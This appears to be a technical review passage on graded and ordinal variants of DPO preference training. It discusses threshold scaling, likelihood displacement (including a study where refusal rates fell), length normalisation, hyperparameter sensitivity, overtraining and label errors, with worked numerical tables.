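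Scale matters more in DPO than in reward modelling because DPO computes the reward gaps from the policy itself. Multiplying every gap by ten gives the policy that RLHF would reach with a tenth of the KL coefficient. If the thresholds between grades grew without limit, the policy would therefore keep moving away from the reference.

The start of DPO training would also be awkward, because s is 0 for every pair and the thresholds can fit only the overall frequency of each grade. If 22% of pairs are ties, for example, the two innermost thresholds would move towards −0.45 and 0.45. As the policy learned to separate the responses, the thresholds would have to spread out, which would also move the policy's targets. In the reward-model experiments, the thresholds had a learning rate a thousand times the network's, so these movements could be fast.

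The penalty on the thresholds has the opposite effect. Suppose it halves them from 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. The targets for "slightly better" and "better" then fall from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios at those targets would differ by 5 and 10 instead of 10 and 20, the same change that doubling β would produce. The running example, at s = 0.5, would already be at its target for "slightly better", so its gradient weight would fall from 0.231 to 0.

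Even with unlimited labels, training with the halved thresholds leads to a gap of about 0.55 if a pair's true gap is 1 and annotators use the original thresholds. λ therefore also controls how far the policy drifts. Researchers comparing ordinal DPO with standard DPO at the same β could mistake the effect of λ for a benefit of the grades, unless they also compared the policies at equal KL.

In ordinal DPO, neither the thresholds nor the penalty on them limits how large the gap can grow for pairs marked "significantly better". When such a pair has only one label, ordinal DPO therefore has the same problem as standard DPO.

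## What these losses do to a model during training

Standard DPO leaves the reward gap unlimited for every pair, while ordinal DPO leaves it unlimited only for the top grade. The losses therefore treat pairs at the bottom of the scale very differently. The table compares five of them on a pair labelled "slightly better", at the running example's gap of 0.5 and at a gap of 3, which the pair might reach later in training. Each number is the derivative of the loss with respect to s. A negative derivative means that training widens the gap, and a positive one means that training narrows it. (The gradient weights given earlier have the opposite sign.)

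| Loss | Setting | Derivative at s = 0.5 | Derivative at s = 3 | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | – | −0.378 | −0.047 | infinite |
| Margin | Margin of 1 | −0.622 | −0.119 | infinite |
| Soft label | p = 0.65 | −0.028 | +0.303 | 0.62 |
| Half the squared error | Target of 1 | −0.5 | +2 | 1 |
| Ordered logit | Thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.231 | +0.742 | 1 |

At β = 0.1 and s = 3, the odds of the preferred response over the other are about 10 trillion times what they were under the reference policy. DPO and the margin loss still increase these odds, although the preferred response is only slightly better. The other three losses reduce them, and the squared error does so most strongly.

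### How both probabilities can fall

Every loss in the table depends on the pair only through s, which is a difference. Training can increase s by making the preferred response more probable, but also by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the second case likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred if both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell over a training run.

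Whether this happens depends on the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A training step moves the parameters along the preferred response's gradient minus the rejected response's gradient. Suppose the squared lengths of these gradients are 1 and 4, and their inner product, which measures how much they overlap, is 1.5. A small step then changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected response's in proportion to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Both fall, but the difference between them grows in proportion to 2. If the inner product were 0.5, the preferred response's log-probability would rise.

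*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that the similarity of the two gradients determines whether the preferred response's log-probability rises or falls. In its example run, that log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

The overlap comes from shared parameters. If each response had its own parameter, every step that widened the gap would raise the preferred response's probability. In a language model, a change that makes one response less likely also affects responses that resemble it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this "semantic spillover". In its experiments, one step on an isolated pair worked as intended, and complications appeared with larger datasets of related responses. But Razin and colleagues found displacement even with only one pair.

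A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a failure. Even the best policy under the RLHF objective makes a response less likely if its reward is below β log Z(x). This can be true of both responses in a pair, and Viano and colleagues describe a case where the model should unlearn both. Whether the fall is harmful depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if it goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

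### Training on "No" and getting "Yes"

Razin and colleagues trace catastrophic displacement to the way a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, such as their negative meaning, and moving in the direction that remains may make "Yes" more likely.

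In an invented example where each vector is a single number, one training step adds the difference between the first two vectors, 0.5, to the hidden embedding.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | −0.5 | 60% | 46% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | −0.75 | 20% | 12% |
| Yes | 1 | +0.5 | 20% | 42% |

"No" was 3 times as likely as "Never" and is now 3.9 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained the most probability.

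Similar shifts occurred in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token responses. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. In OLMo-1B, when "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama 3 8B, when "Sure" was preferred to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the two tokens were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", the gains went mainly to harmless variants like lowercase "yes". These figures are the largest falls during training, so the final probabilities may have been higher.

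### When refusals become less likely

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred response to get a vector H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

This score has the same form as the gradient calculation, where the preferred response's probability falls if the inner product of its gradient with the other response's gradient exceeds its own gradient's squared length. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable parameters, which they aren't in a real model, so the score needed an empirical test.

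The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, while in groups with low scores it rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

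In one safety experiment, researchers used DPO to try to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals, using a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

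Nothing in the training would have made these models more helpful, since it rewarded only refusal. Training on clearly different, human-labeled responses from another source did not cause displacement. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary runs. Lambert says its practical impact isn't well known, but suggests that it may help explain why online methods can outperform DPO.

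### Ways to keep the preferred response likely

The most direct remedy adds a penalty when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Pal and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as DPO-Positive. Its loss is

−log σ( s − βλ × max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x)) )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, the preferred response has a log-ratio of 2, so there is no penalty and the loss is 0.474, as under DPO. If the two log-ratios were −8 and −13 instead, s would still be 0.5, but with λ = 1 the loss would rise to 0.854. In a toy problem from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove both probabilities to zero. DPO-Positive stopped the preferred response from falling but didn't raise it.

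Another option adds a likelihood term, −α log π(y_w | x), so the policy also imitates the preferred response. This worked as intended in the same toy problem, but it's easy to make the term too strong. In the running example, DPO pushes the preferred response's log-probability with a strength of β × 0.378, or about 0.04, and this shrinks as the gap grows. The likelihood term pushes with a constant strength of α, so even α = 0.05 would outweigh DPO. The term also teaches the policy to imitate the preferred response even when it is only the better of two bad ones.

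In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores led to a higher refusal rate than the likelihood term did. *ECHO* (2026) studies a related problem, in which preference training shifts the hidden embeddings in a common direction and the model's vocabulary collapses. A likelihood term didn't prevent that.

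D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored losses, from 2024, give each response its own term. Writing r_w and r_l for the two implicit rewards, one version is

loss = 1 − σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

One version of the loss raises the preferred response's probability above its value under the reference model and lowers the rejected response's probability below its own reference value. A second version, for pairs where even the preferred response is worse than what the model usually writes, lowers both probabilities while widening the gap between them. Choosing between the versions requires a separate rating of each response, which a graded preference label can't replace.

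### Whether grades make displacement better or worse

There seems to be no published measurement of displacement under graded margins, but part of the answer follows from the form of the losses. On any one pair, they all move the parameters along the same line, given by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The grade affects only the size and sign of the step. If a developer trained on that pair alone in very small steps, the policy would follow the same path under every loss, and only its speed and stopping point would differ.

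Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 each time the difference grows by 2, as in the gradient example, and that this rate stays constant. With β = 0.1, the outcomes would be as follows.

| Loss for "slightly better" | Final gap s | Preferred response's log-ratio | Probability relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, p = 0.65 | 0.62 | −1.5 | About 1/5 |
| Squared error or ordered logit, target 1 | 1 | −2.5 | About 1/12 |
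| Standard DPO, stopped at a loss of 0.05 | 3 | −7.5 | About 1/1,800 |
| Margin of 1, stopped at the same loss | 4 | −10 | About 1/22,000 |

A finite target therefore limits displacement but doesn't prevent it, while a margin extends the displacement. The available measurements support the claim about finite targets. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token and UltraFeedback experiments with IPO, which has a finite target, and found similar displacement.

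With many pairs, the losses also differ in which pairs they push hardest. Annotators would probably give a low grade to a preference between two refusals. At the start of training, a soft label pushes on such a pair less than DPO does, and a margin pushes more. If pairs with low grades also tend to have high CHES scores, soft labels should reduce displacement and margins should increase it. That link is plausible but untested, and it may not hold for every pair, because two responses can have similar embeddings and still differ in a way that matters, such as the dose of a medicine. A developer could check by comparing the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference with CHES scores, which would take one pass through the data to compute and no training.

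### Gaps that come from length

Because each log-ratio sums over tokens, a difference in length alone can create a gap between the two responses' log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a preferred response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −2 and a rejected response of 300 tokens has a log-ratio of −6. At β = 0.1, s is then 0.4 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513, although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better.

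Length is connected to displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response. When the preferred response is longer, a uniform rise in token probabilities lowers the loss, and the policy may learn to favour long text.

Length normalisation, which averages each log-ratio over the tokens, makes the gap in this example 0. Liu and colleagues describe RRHF, a method from around the same time as DPO that also normalises by length, ranking responses by their average log-probability per token.

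Normalisation changes how far apart the two log-ratios must be for the policy to meet the margin set by a grade. The table shows the required gap for a margin of 1, using the values of β from Khorasani and colleagues and assuming both responses have the same length.

| Tokens in each response | Without normalisation, β = 0.05 | With normalisation, β = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 360 | 20 | 20 |
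| 1,000 | 20 | 56 |

Without length normalisation, a "slightly better" label requires the same change in the odds for a one-line reply as for an essay. With normalisation, it requires the same average change per token, so the odds must change much more for the essay. It isn't obvious that annotators mean either of these by the grade.

Normalisation also breaks the derivation of DPO. It effectively gives each response its own β, and the prompt term containing Z(x) cancels only if the two responses have the same length.

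Length can also distort a learned noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margins, average response length and gaps per token, but response lengths vary more for one of them. Without normalisation, fitting the scale can give the two prompts different values of q, which a developer might mistake for a difference in annotators' uncertainty. Normalising removes the difference in this example. In their main experiment, the normalised method with a learned scale also wrote shorter responses than DPO on average, so its higher win rate didn't come from longer answers.

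### Learning rate and β

The choice of settings can matter more than whether DPO is used at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of pairwise comparisons. DPO improved on the supervised fine-tuned model by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

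On the same scale, the 54.8% win rate that Khorasani and colleagues found for a fixed graded margin is about 33 points, and their best method's 65.3% is about 110. The experiments used different models and data, but a poorly tuned baseline could easily produce differences of this size.

Good settings didn't transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the best learning rate generally fell as models grew. The best setting also depended on the test. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and on tests of fixed skills such as mathematics with 2 × 10⁻⁶.

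Validation loss is a poor guide to these choices. Mahadik and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.10 to 0.18 between validation loss and benchmark results across all model sizes. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat results. A graded loss may therefore fit held-out grades well and still produce a worse policy.

Changing the loss also changes the best learning rate, because the losses have derivatives of different sizes at the start of training, where s = 0. The table gives these sizes for each grade, using the running example's margins, probabilities, targets and thresholds.

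| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Significantly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Soft label | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Half the squared error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordered logit | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

If the data contains equal numbers of each grade, the average gradient at the start of training is almost seven times as large with the squared-error loss as with the soft-label loss. A test that uses one learning rate for every loss may therefore mostly show which loss that rate suits, even with an optimiser that adapts its step size.

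### Training for too long

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked displacement over four passes through a dataset of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 judged summaries from each trained model against those from the original Llama 3 8B Instruct.

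| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Pipano and colleagues base their own method, SquaredPO, on an analysis of the KL penalty. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the response contributes t log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, instead of at 1. The full penalty is still lowest at the reference policy, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But they prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under that partial penalty cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference value or less.

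SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, so the implicit reward becomes β(log t)/t. In the running example, the reward is 0.03 for the preferred response and −6.03 for the rejected one. The gap is about 6 instead of 0.5, so the loss barely pushes the two responses further apart. Much of the protection against preferred responses becoming less likely may come from satisfying the loss sooner. Preferred summaries still became less likely, but by much less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling in every later pass.

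The results show that SquaredPO avoids the damage from overtraining, but not that it trains a better model. SquaredPO stayed close to 50%, and DPO's best result was only 51.8%, so there was little to gain on this task. After one pass, the two methods were also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Stopping DPO after one pass avoids most of the damage.

Some reports of displacement describe a milder pattern. In a vision-language experiment from *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses under DPO rose and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Nearly all of the gap between them came from suppressing rejected responses. A reward of +2 means the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference policy, so this wouldn't count as displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

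### Wrong winners and wrong grades

A label can be reversed, naming the wrong winner, or it can name the right winner with the wrong grade. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 10% increase in reversed labels lowered the win rate by 30%. The table shows the derivatives for three errors, with the value for the correct grade in brackets.

| Loss | Wrong winner, "slightly better", s = −3 | Grade 1 recorded as 3, s = 1 | Grade 3 recorded as 1, s = 3 |
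|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −0.953 | −0.269 (−0.269) | −0.047 (−0.047) |
| Margin | −0.982 | −0.881 (−0.500) | −0.119 (−0.500) |
| Soft label | −0.603 | −0.219 (+0.081) | +0.303 (+0.003) |
| Half the squared error | −4 | −2 (0) | +2 (0) |
| Ordered logit | −0.960 | −0.818 (0) | +0.742 (−0.378) |

In the first case, the label is wrong and the policy already ranks the responses correctly, so s is negative relative to the label. All five losses push hard to reverse the ranking, and the squared error pushes hardest. Xu and colleagues' loss, which allows for reversed labels, pushes only weakly. With a 10% chance of error, its derivative here is −0.262, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes more confident that the label is wrong. When the policy is confidently wrong, this loss also makes a correct label less effective.

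When the winner is right but the grade is wrong, standard DPO is unaffected because it never uses the grade, but all the graded losses are affected. This is an advantage of binary labels, because annotators often agree on which response is better but not on how much better. With the ordered logit loss, recording a slight preference as a significant one is worse in one respect than the reverse error, because it removes the upper limit on the gap.

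Random errors in grades partly cancel across similar pairs, but exaggerating every target by the same factor acts like a lower β. Existing tests offer only limited reassurance. RDPO tolerated swapped ratings when its margins were modest. Moving grades by one step hardly affected how well ordinal reward models ranked responses, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far a policy would drift.

### Comparing many variants at once

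Researchers who propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026), for example, reports a 12.0% relative improvement in win rate over an existing method on one Mistral model, and better results than a carefully tuned SimPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) instead implements 20 DPO variants in one code base and uses each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at school mathematics problems.

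None of the variants was significantly better than standard DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. The variants included IPO, conservative DPO, DPO-Positive and an anchored loss, so neither finite targets nor remedies for displacement gave a detectable gain. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. The best variant, ORPO, reached 53.9%, but this gain wasn't significant after correcting for 19 comparisons, so the experiment could have missed real improvements of several points.

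The variants had identical settings, which may have suited some methods better than others. Li used β = 0.1 throughout and gave SimPO a margin of 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, meeting that margin would require the preferred response's typical token to be about 148 times as probable as the rejected response's, which probably contributed to SimPO's poor result. Yet with the same β and margin, SimPO was the best method on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO, so results at one model size may not hold at another.

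The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, differed by 19.3 points on the school problems but by only 0.5 points on harder competition mathematics. Li estimates that changing the loss function is worth about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The one-point estimate seems too low even for Li's own experiments, where the four preference losses at 7 billion parameters ranged from 80.2% to 85.8%.

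None of Li's 20 variants used graded human labels. Matrenok and colleagues' comparison is closer to the right test because it tuned every method equally. But its scores came from a reward model, and the only loss it tested on score gaps was a squared error. A fair test of graded losses would tune the learning rate and β separately for each loss. Not every setting would need a full run, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20–30% of training.
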